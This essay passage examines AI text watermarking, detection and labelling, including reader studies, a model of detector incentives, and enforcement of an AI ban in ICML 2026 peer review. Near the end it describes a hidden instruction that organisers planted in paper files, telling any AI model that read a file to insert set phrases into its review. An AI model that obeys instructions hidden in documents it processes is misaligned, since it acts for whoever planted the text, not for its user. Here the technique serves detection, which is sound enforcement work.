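Demands for writers to prove their work is their own began before watermarks. Four days before Anthropic announced its watermark, Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, urged readers to keep records of how they write. When two Canadian prize winners were suspected of using AI in November, their accusers relied on stylistic detectors. According to Trace & Address' *Defending the Human* (2026), the detectors' percentage scores spread online without the companies' warning that a score is not proof.

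Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, concludes that marks will change little, because any suspicious reader who would use Anthropic's detector could already have used Pangram. Mowshowitz expects people to get used to marks quickly and notes that anyone judging by eye makes far more mistakes than a watermark test. He also says a worried writer can run a text through the detector before publishing. As of December, novelists don't have access to Anthropic's detector, though the company plans to widen access.

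Marks also do not help wrongly accused writers defend themselves, because a missing mark does not prove that a person wrote the text. A poet whom Pangram has wrongly flagged cannot clear their name by showing that the poem lacks Claude's watermark.

Fuller disclosure might answer Carpenter's complaint about yes-or-no flags. Antephase's *Watermark Theater* (2026) comes with a log of each change a machine made to the essay, such as turning a phrase into a link, with the time to the thousandth of a second. Readers can see that the machine did very little, but they have to trust the log, and few writers would bother to keep one.

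### Keys that only the company holds

If a university with access to Anthropic's detector gets a positive result on a student's essay, the student cannot repeat the test, and an outside expert can do so only with Anthropic's permission. Gruber has this situation in mind when he writes on Daring Fireball that "Secrets are the poison here". Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* argues that a useful watermark would be one anyone can check. He would object to a secret watermark even if it did not harm the prose.

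Fairoze, Garg and colleagues describe a mark of the kind he wants in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. It uses a digital signature. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching published key but can't forge it. The software hides the signature in the text one bit at a time. It draws the next few words as usual and applies a public formula that turns them into a 0 or a 1. If the result matches the next bit of the signature, the software keeps the words. Otherwise, it draws again. Every phrase is one the model might have produced without the mark, so nobody can spot the mark without the published key.

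A signature almost never matches by chance, so a company could open this test to everyone without causing many false positives. But signatures typically run to hundreds of bits. At four words per bit, a 300-bit signature needs 1,200 words, which is fine for a chapter but far too long for most poems. Cheats could also use an open test to check whether they had reworded a text enough, a danger Mowshowitz sees with any detector they can query.

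Neither difficulty justifies preventing accused writers from having their own text tested. Anthropic could run the test at a writer's request and release the score without revealing the key.

Carpenter also fears that hidden marks could identify the writer. Investigators used invisible printer dots to help trace Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor who leaked a classified report, and he sees no technical reason a company could not link marked text to a user. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information. Goedecke thinks tracing individuals this way is implausible, because the company would need a separate key for each user and would have to test the text against all of them. With 300 million users and a test that wrongly matches one user in a million, about 300 innocent people would match. A company that wanted to know who generated a text could instead keep a copy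 of every response.

### "Grey" or "overcast"

When Anthropic explained its watermark, it said that the choice between words such as "grey" and "overcast" usually doesn't matter much to the reader, which offended people who write for a living. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* replied that the words are only sometimes interchangeable, and that a writer may pick one because of a teacher's habit, a private joke or the mood of the morning. The article quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who says that Anthropic "declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

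Gruber's example is the difference between "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity". He also points out that Anthropic accepts the need for exact wording in code. He argues that good prose needs it just as much, although readers can make sense of sloppy prose, whereas sloppy code fails to run.

Poets would mostly agree with him that synonyms are not interchangeable. Gruber quotes a 1977 interview in which the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges said that choosing "Holy Ghost" or "Holy Spirit" would make all the difference in a poem, because "ghost" is a dark Saxon word and "spirit" a light Latin one. In The Friday Poem's *Outflanking Instapoets, blowing trumpets, and the revenge of the humanities*, a poet recalls asking two computer science students for a program that would replace each word of a poem with one from a thesaurus, which produced "semi-nonsense".

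Watermarks don't necessarily make Claude's own prose worse. The thesaurus program ignored context, but a watermarked model picks from words it already considers likely at that point in the sentence. As Aaronson replied to Gruber, the model was choosing among those words at random anyway. In Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, the software developer Daniel Jalkut adds that a mark is as likely to improve a sentence as to spoil it, because there is no single correct word for the model to depart from.

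Gruber accepts in his follow-up that models choose at random and that this improves their prose. He still thinks a different source of randomness would very likely do some damage, and asks to see examples. Goedecke provided some in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*. He had an open model answer ten questions three times each, with Google's watermark on one of the three answers, and invited readers to find it, but they couldn't. This is a better test than Gemini's thumbs-up buttons, which Gruber and 404 Media both dismissed as a measure of writing, because the readers were comparing the texts and looking for a difference. The critics have the weaker case on the quality of Claude's prose.

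A poet who chooses between "ghost" and "spirit" unaided isn't using a watermarking key. 404 Media's writer decided partway through the article that the real problem was AI-generated text, marked or not. The remaining complaint is that careful writers would lose out if editors and readers came to see word choice as unimportant, but nobody has shown that watermarking has this effect.

Watermarking even gives poets an argument in favour of marks, because a watermark is strongest where the model rates several words as about equally likely, and those are the places where a poet works hardest.

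### Whether it matters who wrote a text

Gruber advises readers "not to care" whether a person or a model wrote something. He argues that they can tell whether a text is good, and should read it if it is and stop if it isn't. Someone who enjoys a piece and later learns that a model wrote it has still read something good.

The idea that a text stands apart from its author long predates chatbots. According to a summary published by the investment firm a16z, the French critic Roland Barthes argued that readers should look for a text's meaning in the text itself and its relation to other texts, rather than in its author. In a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, Dan Power finds no fundamental difference between texts assembled by people and those assembled by AI. But Power also warns that writers should take inspiration from AI sparingly or risk losing touch with their humanity. Even if the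 texts are alike, how they were made may still matter to the writer.

The main opposing argument comes from Gruber's friend Dan Moren, who argues in *LLMs aren’t writing* that a person's choice between "leaped" and "jumped" tells the reader something about that person, while a model's choice doesn't, because there is no writer. Moren asks why anyone who cares so much about words would have AI generate them. Gruber grants that there is no mind behind AI text, but he reads chatbots' answers every day and wants them clear and well phrased.

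They are partly talking about different kinds of reading. Gruber's rule works well for someone who asks a chatbot a factual question and wants a good answer. Even then, knowing where a text came from can help a reader decide how far to trust it. kingcnut reads familiar writers and ChatGPT with different degrees of scepticism, but can't do so when generated text appears under a person's name.

Gruber's rule works less well for poems. In PN Review's *Editorial* (2026), the poetry magazine's editor describes asking ChatGPT for a poem in his own style. The result had his repetitions, mid-line pauses and strained diction, "not quite parody, not quite poem". He thought a casual acquaintance might have taken it as a sign that he was writing again. Judging by the text alone, the acquaintance would have been wrong about who wrote the poem, which was the one thing that made it interesting.

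In Mann's (2023) *I ASK AI TO WRITE A POEM FOR MY LOVER*, the lover says that AI wouldn't write "shit" into a love poem, or feel the urge to write one at all. The poem then allows that nobody owns language, but insists that "these birds / on a wire are yours alone". Not every poet sees AI as a rival. Sasha Stiles, whose AI-assisted *A Living Poem* appeared at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, regards poetry and AI as expressions of the same impulse, according to Scientific American's *Poetry was humanity’s first language technology. AI is the next*. A mark wouldn't burden a poet who works with AI as openly as Stiles does.

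Gruber's advice is hard to reconcile with the other objections. If nobody cared who wrote a text, a mark on Lopp's book would not hurt Lopp, and suspicion of using AI could not hurt a poet. Gruber can answer that people are wrong to care and that marks encourage them to care. But the commenters who want no AI in Lopp's books are the people Lopp hopes will buy them.

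## What the absence of a mark tells a reader

If a test finds no mark in a text, that is good evidence of a human author when nearly all the AI text in circulation carries a detectable mark, but almost no evidence when hardly any does. Readers may interpret a missing mark differently, and psychologists have run experiments on what they conclude.

### How far to trust an unmarked text

Suppose people wrote 700 of 1,000 texts and AI models wrote the other 300. If 60% of the AI texts carry a mark the reader can detect, and the test never flags a human text, it will find 180 marked texts. People wrote 700 of the remaining 820, so finding no mark raises the chance that a person wrote a text from 70% to about 85%.

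Let h be the share of texts that people wrote, and c the coverage, meaning the share of AI text that carries a detectable mark. The general formula is then:

P(human, given no mark) = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − c))

Finding no mark multiplies the odds that a person wrote a text by 1/(1 − c), where c is coverage. This factor is 10 at 90% coverage, 2.5 at 60% and only 1.1 at 10%. The table gives the chance that a person wrote an unmarked text.

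| Share of all texts that people wrote | Coverage 10% | Coverage 60% | Coverage 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| 50% | 53% | 71% | 91% |
| 70% | 72% | 85% | 96% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

Coverage is probably about 10% for short poems, because watermarks are hard to detect in them. Finding no mark raises a reader's confidence that a person wrote the poem only from 70% to 72%, so an honest poet gains almost nothing. An editor who starts at 70% and wants to be 95% sure needs 88% coverage.

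The starting share of human-written texts depends on the source. It is high for letters from an old friend and may be low for product reviews by strangers. False positives hardly change the figures. If the test flagged 1% of human texts, the 85% in the example would still be 85%, although seven honest writers would have to explain a flagged text.

### What keeps coverage low

Nobody seems to have measured coverage, and there are several reasons to expect it to be well below 90%.

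AI text from open models, or from ChatGPT outside the EU, usually carries no mark. Claude's older text is unmarked too, so editors won't find a mark in a novel that someone generated with it in 2025, however good the detectors become.

People who want to pass off AI text as their own also have a reason to choose a model that doesn't mark its output, so the marked share of AI text is probably lower among submissions than overall. If that share is 30% instead of 60%, the chance that a person wrote an unmarked submission falls from 85% to 77%.

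Coverage also depends on how many companies' keys a reader has. Suppose that companies that mark their text produce 80% of the AI text in a publisher's pile, that Claude alone produces 30%, and that 72% of marked text is still detectable when it arrives. With every key, the publisher would have coverage of 58%, and unmarked work would have an 85% chance of being human. With only Anthropic's key, coverage would be 22% and the chance 75%.

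Marks are also weak in short or factual texts. At the density of Raschka's weather example, a sonnet contains about 24 two-way choices. A prize jury that tests thousands of poems might want to flag no more than one human poem in a thousand, so it would require at least 20 matches with the key. If each choice in a marked sonnet has a 70% chance of matching, the sonnet will typically score about 17 and has only an 11% chance of reaching 20. An equally strict test would catch about 84% of marked essays of nearly 500 words. Some generated poems may have no mark, since the Code of Practice exempts short texts.

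People can also remove marks, and ordinary heavy editing weakens them.

This applies only to readers who have a detector. Other readers can't see watermarks, only AI labels. As Stan noted, even a wholly AI-written news article can lack a label, so a missing label on prose is also weak evidence that a person wrote it.

### From fake news to AI labels

Research on what people infer from a missing label began with misinformation. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines but not others. The warnings lowered readers' trust in the headlines that carried them, but readers trusted the headlines without warnings more than people who had seen no warnings did. Readers seem to have reasoned that if fact-checkers were flagging false stories, an unflagged story had probably passed their checks.

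Missing warnings had a small effect. In the first experiment, a warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 3.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a missing warning raised it by about 1.1. With larger warnings in the second experiment, both effects grew, but the effect of a missing warning was still about a third as large as that of a warning. Engineers Ireland's *the catch to putting warning labels on fake news* reports that 6,739 US residents took part and that "Verified" tags on true stories removed the effect of missing warnings. Explaining the labelling policy to participants did not remove it, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

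False stories that escaped a warning gained credibility, which was bad news for fact-checkers. People who welcome marks on AI text hope for much the same effect, since the unmarked work that gained credibility would include honest human writing, though it would also include any AI text that escaped marking.

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether labels on manipulated media would make people assume that everything else was untouched. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) measured how far labels reduce belief in AI images. They suggested that labels might also have an "implied authenticity effect" on unlabelled images, but their experiments did not test for it.

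Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants said whether the event in each picture had really happened.

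Both labels reduced people's belief in the images that carried them, by 0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.28 for "Misleading". Belief in unlabelled images rose about one-fifth as much, by 0.057 standard deviations (roughly two points on a scale from 0 to 100).

The labelled groups saw nine unlabelled images, six of them real. Someone who knew only this would have put the chance that an unlabelled image was real at 67%, up from 50%. The actual rise was about a ninth as large. The comparison is unfair to participants, since they didn't know how many AI images lacked labels and could judge the pictures by eye. Still, they inferred much less from the missing label than those proportions justified.

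Real photographs gained 2.4 points and unlabelled AI images gained 1.1, but only the first gain was statistically significant. Honest creators would want this pattern, but Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to establish a difference between the two gains. The participants were also young and unusually skilled with the internet.

A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, points the same way. It reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some of the AI images carried labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. The labels also disadvantaged honest users of AI, because people became less willing to believe and share a labelled post even when its claim was true.

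Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, looked for the effect in political images and found almost none overall. They attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Seeing labelled images made people judge later unlabelled ones more authentic, but it also made them more sceptical in general. Their result may apply better to writers than the German one, because they measured whether people thought a human had made an image. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked only whether an event had taken place, which has no equivalent for a poem.

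### Doubt without any labels

The scepticism that Sanderson and colleagues describe may already be widespread. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 UK adults read the same article about protests in California. Some saw it with the original news agency photograph, and others with a closely matched AI image. Half of each group also saw a line beneath the picture that gave its source. Participants then had to say whether the picture was AI-generated.

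| What readers saw | Share who said the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with the agency's credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image with an AI label | 51.6% |

Nearly half the people who saw a real photograph without a credit took it for AI. That figure probably overstates how many had doubts while reading, because the question itself raised the possibility. Participants also could not answer "unsure", and yes-or-no answers near 50% look a lot like guessing. The small effect of the credit is more discouraging for human creators. A credit from a known agency plainly states that a photograph has a human origin, but it reduced the mistake by only four percentage points.

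People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the outlet's newsletter, whichever picture they had seen. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief about a picture's origin matters more than its actual origin. That fits their data, but participants formed these beliefs themselves, so people who already disliked the article may have been more likely to suspect the picture. When the researchers looked only at differences in belief caused by their labels, the effect on newsletter requests was too imprecise to confirm, but the effect on the outlet's perceived quality remained.

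Such doubt may depend on readers believing that they are seeing a mixture of human and AI text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by hosts or by AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed that they were seeing some profiles of each kind, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, describes Amazon as such a mixture, where suspicion can fall on any title. A marking scheme could help readers tell the two kinds of text apart, but it would also remind them that both are present.

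### The one test on words

So far, all the experiments that found that labels on AI work raise trust in unlabelled work have used images. The only comparable test on words seems to be *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), which used news headlines of a sentence or two, each shown with a picture.

In the first of two experiments, 1,976 Americans saw sixteen headlines, half written by journalists and half by ChatGPT. In one group, four of the eight AI headlines carried a label. The unlabelled headlines showed no statistically significant gain, whether journalists or ChatGPT had written them.

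The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and UK, had the same result, but its design made a gain hard to detect. The researchers told everyone beforehand that any AI headline would carry a label. The comparison group saw no labels, so they already had good reason to think humans wrote all ten headlines, and labels could add little reassurance.

The results also don't rule out an effect as small as the one for images. Unlabelled headlines scored 0.04 points higher on a six-point scale when labels were present, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. On a scale from 0 to 100, the top of that range is 2.2 points, slightly more than the gain in the German study. Participants were also rating accuracy and their willingness to share, so the study could have missed a change in their views about who wrote a headline.

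Altay and Gilardi's results are clearer on suspicion. Seeing labelled headlines did not lower people's trust in news or journalists in either experiment. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, similarly found that an AI label on one article did not make people more worried about misinformation online. So there is about as little evidence that labels cause general distrust as there is that they reassure readers.

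### Identical prose under different labels

An unmarked text can gain at most the difference between how readers treat prose they believe a person wrote and how they treat the same prose when they believe a model wrote it. Researchers have measured this difference by giving people identical text under different labels, and it varies widely depending on why people are reading.

Labeling a policy argument as AI-written has close to no effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on a subject such as drug imports or pay for college athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The message shifted support for the policy by almost ten points out of 100.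 The labels made no significant difference to that shift, although 92% of those who saw one believed it. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more favorable, and the researchers chose subjects on which few people have firm opinions.

For news, the difference is small. Wang and colleagues gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC page. A closing line saying that ChatGPT had produced it reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the range. It also reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it.

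Altay and Gilardi found a penalty of similar size, which arose because readers who saw "AI-generated" with no explanation assumed a model had done everything. The penalty disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only improved the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. This could be some comfort to people whose books carry a mark because Claude tidied them, provided readers learn what Claude did. Human headlines that the researchers mislabelled as AI lost as much credibility as the AI ones.

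The evidence on fiction is less clear. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude write two stories of about 200 words and gave one to each of 254 Americans, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. These differences could easily be chance, and the sample was too small to detect subtle ones, but they give no sign that readers rate a story higher when it has no label.

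The labels did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Typical estimates of the writing time were 148 minutes under the human name, 75 with no author line and 6 under Claude's. So readers gave an unlabelled story credit for effort, though perhaps less than they gave one under a human name, since the gap between 148 and 75 fell just short of statistical significance. In all three groups, people who thought the story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story under Claude's name, while readers who were keen on AI showed little or no such preference.

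Experienced readers of serious fiction might react differently from people paid two dollars to read a cheerful vignette, and the best evidence on literary prose does show a bias towards text labelled as human. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) used *Exercises in Style*, the 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles. The experiment compared Queneau's versions with GPT-4's, shown without labels, with true labels or with the labels swapped. The 556 participants favoured whatever carried the human label, and so did 13 AI models. Readers could count the same feature of a passage for or against it, depending on who they thought had written it. In a second experiment, with only AI models as judges, the bias was about 26 percentage points. A publisher who used a model to sift submissions would probably introduce the same bias.

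The difference is largest in personal messages, where readers are judging the sender. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback on a project, all written by ChatGPT. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence. People who believed Alex had written the email word by word rated Alex 1.33 standard deviations higher than people who knew a chatbot had written it.

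Poems are probably closer to the personal messages than to the policy arguments, because many people read a poem partly as contact with its writer. No experiment here tested this directly.

### What readers assume when nobody tells them

Zhu and Molnar also included two groups who did not know where the email came from, and whose ratings are the most relevant to unmarked prose. The researchers gave one group no information and did not mention AI before the ratings. The other group read a description of chatbots and learned that Alex might have used one or written every word.

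| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote the email | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used a chatbot | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about whether Alex had used AI rated Alex just as highly as people who knew that Alex had written every word. They assumed Alex was the author without considering AI, even though 46% of the sample had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Raising the possibility of AI use lowered Alex's rating by 0.3. From the size of that drop, Zhu and Molnar infer that people in the uncertain group put the chance of AI authorship at only 19%.

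Readers who have never thought about AI already assume unmarked prose is human, so marking AI text would not raise their trust. But it could restore trust among readers who have begun to doubt that assumption.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 19% chance that AI wrote the email, then learns that a test with 60% coverage found no mark. By the formula above, the chance falls to about 9%. If impressions follow the odds, as Zhu and Molnar assume, Alex's rating rises from 0.13 to 0.27. It would rise to 0.36 at 90% coverage, but only to 0.15 at the 10% coverage that suits a short poem. All three ratings are below the 0.43 that Alex gets from a reader who never wondered whether AI wrote the email.

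So publicity about marks could reduce trust in honest writers by more than clean results restore, if it reaches readers who were not suspicious before. The publicity would help those writers if most readers are already suspicious. Zhu and Molnar collected their answers in November 2024, and readers may well be warier now. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, also from 2024, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. But the researchers had asked them who wrote it, and Zhu and Molnar's uncertain group shows how much raising the subject can affect readers.

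Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes a larger version of the study, with more than 1,300 participants and the same four conditions, which again found a clear penalty for messages that people knew were AI-generated. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared unlabeled AI-altered posts with unlabeled human ones and found no significant difference in trust. Readers did find posts more credible when AI had added material, even though nobody had checked that material.

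### An experiment on prose

No published experiment appears to have tested whether labelling some AI stories, essays or poems changes how readers see the unlabelled ones, though such an experiment would not be hard to design.

Each reader would get twelve short pieces, six by people and six by models, matched for subject and length. The researchers would divide the readers at random into four groups:

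- readers who see no labels and hear nothing about AI
- readers who see no labels but learn that models wrote some of the pieces
- readers who learn the same and see labels on three of the six AI pieces
- readers who learn the same and see labels on five of the six

After each piece, readers would estimate the chance that a person wrote it, rate how much they liked it, and say whether they would pay to read more by the same writer. The last question matters because readers can come to believe that a poem is human-written and still not value it more.

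Comparing the two groups without labels would show how much trust human writers lose when readers start thinking about AI. The labelled groups would show how much of that trust the labels restore. With three AI pieces labelled, six of the nine unlabelled pieces are human, or 67%. With five labelled, it is six of seven, or 86%. Readers who consider what share of the AI pieces is labelled should trust unlabelled work more in the second case, and it would be useful to know whether they do.

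A variation could test the worry about poems. Half the readers would judge essays and half would judge sonnets, and all would be told that the detector usually misses marks in texts as short as a sonnet. If they trusted unmarked sonnets as much as unmarked essays, the marking scheme would be leading them to trust generated poems that it usually fails to catch.

If the effect on prose is as small as the one Pawelczyk and colleagues found for images, the experiment would need about 4,800 readers in each group to detect it reliably when every reader judges a single piece. It would need far fewer if each reader judged all twelve. A smaller study that found no effect would not settle the question any more than Altay and Gilardi's study of headlines did.

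The case for marking requires that readers who saw labels value unlabelled human work more than readers who never heard about AI do. If they value it more than only those readers who heard about AI but saw no labels, then marks repair some of the damage suspicion does, and whether writers benefit depends on how suspicious their readers already were.

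## Whether the risk of detection deters undisclosed AI use

How much readers can trust unmarked text also depends on how writers respond to detection. Supporters of marking expect more people to write unaided as the chance of getting caught rises. In the earlier calculation, for example, the cheater switched to honest work once that chance reached 60%. Padolsey and other critics expect people to keep using AI and hide it better.

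This calculation can't show whether the risk of detection deters undisclosed AI use, because it includes only two choices for the writer. In practice, writers can also decide how much of the work to give to AI and how much time to spend rewriting its output.

### How a detector can increase AI use

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes these choices. In the model, each text has several attributes. The detector measures one, such as the number of stock phrases typical of chatbots, and flags any text that scores above a cut-off. A text's quality depends on all its attributes, including some that the detector does not measure, such as how interesting the argument is.

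The writer chooses what share of the work to give to AI, from none to all. Giving it half produces a text halfway between what the writer would have written alone and what the model would have written. The writer can then rewrite the text to reduce the flagged attribute. Both writing and rewriting take effort, and the writer picks the combination that gives the highest value of:

quality − penalty if flagged − effort of writing − effort of rewriting

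Rewriting always takes more effort than the improvement in quality is worth, so nobody would do it without a detector.

Suppose an essayist's unaided draft has ideas worth 50 and four stock phrases, while an AI draft has ideas worth 55 and ten stock phrases. Each stock phrase lowers the quality by 3. Writing unaided takes 10 units of effort, searching a draft for stock phrases takes 12 however many there are, and replacing each one takes 2. The detector flags any text with more than two stock phrases, and the penalty for being flagged is 50.

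| What the essayist does | Value without a detector | Value with a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Writes unaided and leaves the text alone | 28 | −22 |
| Uses AI and leaves the text alone | 25 | −25 |
| Writes unaided and replaces the stock phrases | 20 | 20 |
| Uses AI and replaces the stock phrases | 23 | 23 |

A detector leads the essayist, who would otherwise write unaided, to use AI and clean up the result. The AI draft's main fault was its stock phrases, but the essayist now has to search any draft for them, even one written unaided. That fault therefore matters less, and the essayist chooses the AI draft for its better ideas. A harsher penalty would change nothing, because the essayist avoids it by cleaning up the draft.

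A detector can push people towards AI only if it would have flagged their text anyway, because everyone else can carry on as before without a penalty. A detector flags unaided writing only by mistake, so one with few false positives will rarely push honest writers towards AI.

Detecting text watermarks is even less likely to increase AI use. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that detection never increases AI use if the flagged attribute doesn't make the text worse. A watermark consists of matches with a secret key, which don't make the text worse, so removing them can't make an AI draft more attractive than it was before.

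A detector can also lower quality. Suppose a weaker writer's unaided essay would score 30 for quality and have no stock phrases. AI could write one with ideas that score 60 and ten stock phrases, each of which lowers the score by 1. Without a detector, the writer has AI write the whole essay, which scores 50. If a detector flags essays with more than five stock phrases and rewriting is too laborious, the writer has AI do only half the work. The ideas then score 45 and five stock phrases remain, so the essay scores 40. Readers who value human work might still prefer this essay because a person did half of it, but quality in the model depends only on the text.

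In the model, writers know exactly where a detector's cut-off is. That is roughly true of Pangram, which anyone can try, but not of Anthropic's private detector.

### Words that rose and then fell

The model also predicts that the flagged attribute will become more common when AI arrives and less common once people start looking for it. Jagadeesan and colleagues tested this on abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv, sampling 3,000 a month from 2013 to 2025. For each of nine overlapping three-year periods, they found the 100 words whose frequency had changed most and used a language model to sort them into style words and topic words.

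Far more style words rose and then fell in use from 2022 to 2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less. A new research fashion would have affected mainly topic words, so the change is probably related to AI writing.

It is less clear why use of these words fell again. Authors may have learned which words look suspicious and removed them, but newer models may also use those words less, and Jagadeesan and colleagues make no causal claim. The fall also does not show that authors used AI less, since an author can delete "delve" from a generated abstract and keep the rest.

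Other habits were still spreading in late 2025. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the share of medical preprints with an em-dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, reaching 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025.

### Writers told that software would check them

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a Claude chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions, and the other nine did not. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which a human had written. The judges did not know that both writers had the chatbot. Over 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time.

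The warning hardly changed how much AI text people handed in. Tabach scored each piece from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched something the chatbot had written. The median was 0.953 for warned writers and 0.978 for the others, so the typical piece in both groups was close to a straight copy. Warned writers did spend longer on each piece, about 11.5 minutes on average compared with 9.5, and sent the chatbot more messages.

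This looks more like hiding than deterrence, but the evidence for either is thin. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two pieces about three times in four. Without them, the figure for warned writers falls from 54% to 52%. In the remaining 1,821 comparisons, a gap from 50% at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They reuse the same 41 texts, so chance could explain the result more easily than that. Tabach also assigned people to the groups alternately instead of at random.

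The notice also mentioned no penalty, and no teacher or editor was going to read the result. The experiment therefore shows little about what people do when their job or book contract is at risk.

Plagiarism software offers a comparison from settings with real consequences. Tabach cites a study in which plagiarism among medical students fell from 21% to 2% across successive year groups after their school introduced the software and penalties. At the University of Botswana, warning students about the software reduced plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. But students know they can avoid plagiarism by not copying, while a writer warned about a stylistic detector may not know what writing it will flag as AI.

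### A ban that reviewers had agreed to

The best field evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where thousands of researchers reviewed one another's papers under one of two rules. One banned all AI use. The other allowed reviewers to use AI to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the organisers took 1,920 reviewers who would accept either rule and randomly assigned them to a ban on AI use or a looser rule that allowed polishing. Pangram rated 48.2% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. The ban therefore reduced the share rated as containing AI text by a fifth, from about 65% to 52%. Pangram can't tell permitted polishing from forbidden drafting, so some of that fall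 was in uses that the looser rule allowed.

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file, invisible to human readers, for any AI model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from 170,000 and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of about 53,000 reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

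Most reviewers who broke the rule were not caught. If about half the reviews under the ban contained AI text, as Pangram's ratings suggest, the check caught about 3% of the reviews that did. The rate is higher for people than for reviews. About 11,300 reviewers were under the ban, and in an anonymous survey of those who had not been caught, 22.5% admitted using AI. That would mean the check caught roughly one rule-breaker in six, or fewer if some did not admit it in the survey.

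Fear of the check therefore probably explains only part of the ban's effect. Among reviewers who said they had not used AI and gave a reason, 62% mentioned following the rules. Others said they wanted to form their own judgement or didn't trust AI to review papers. The experiment compared two rules, and everyone under the ban faced the same check, so it can't separate respect for a rule from fear of getting caught. A trial could separate them by banning AI for all reviewers and checking only half.

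The ICML results partly support Mowshowitz, who says that almost nobody bothers to evade detectors. Agarwal and colleagues write that the check was easy to evade and publicly known for almost the whole review period. Even so, it caught 506 people, and 51 of them had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Most of them had papers of their own at stake.

But most of the others did not have to evade anything, because the check was designed to catch only the most careless use. If a stricter check made careless use riskier, some of them might take more trouble to hide their AI use. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) likewise argues that detection catches careless rule-breakers and pushes determined ones to hide better. Mowshowitz's observation describes how people behave when detection is weak, so it is a poor guide to how they would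 behave if detection were strong.

### Rules that nobody checks

Academic journals often have rules on AI use but do little to enforce them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5.2 million papers in 5,114 journals. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, which nearly always required authors to disclose its use. AI text increased just as fast in those journals as in the rest.

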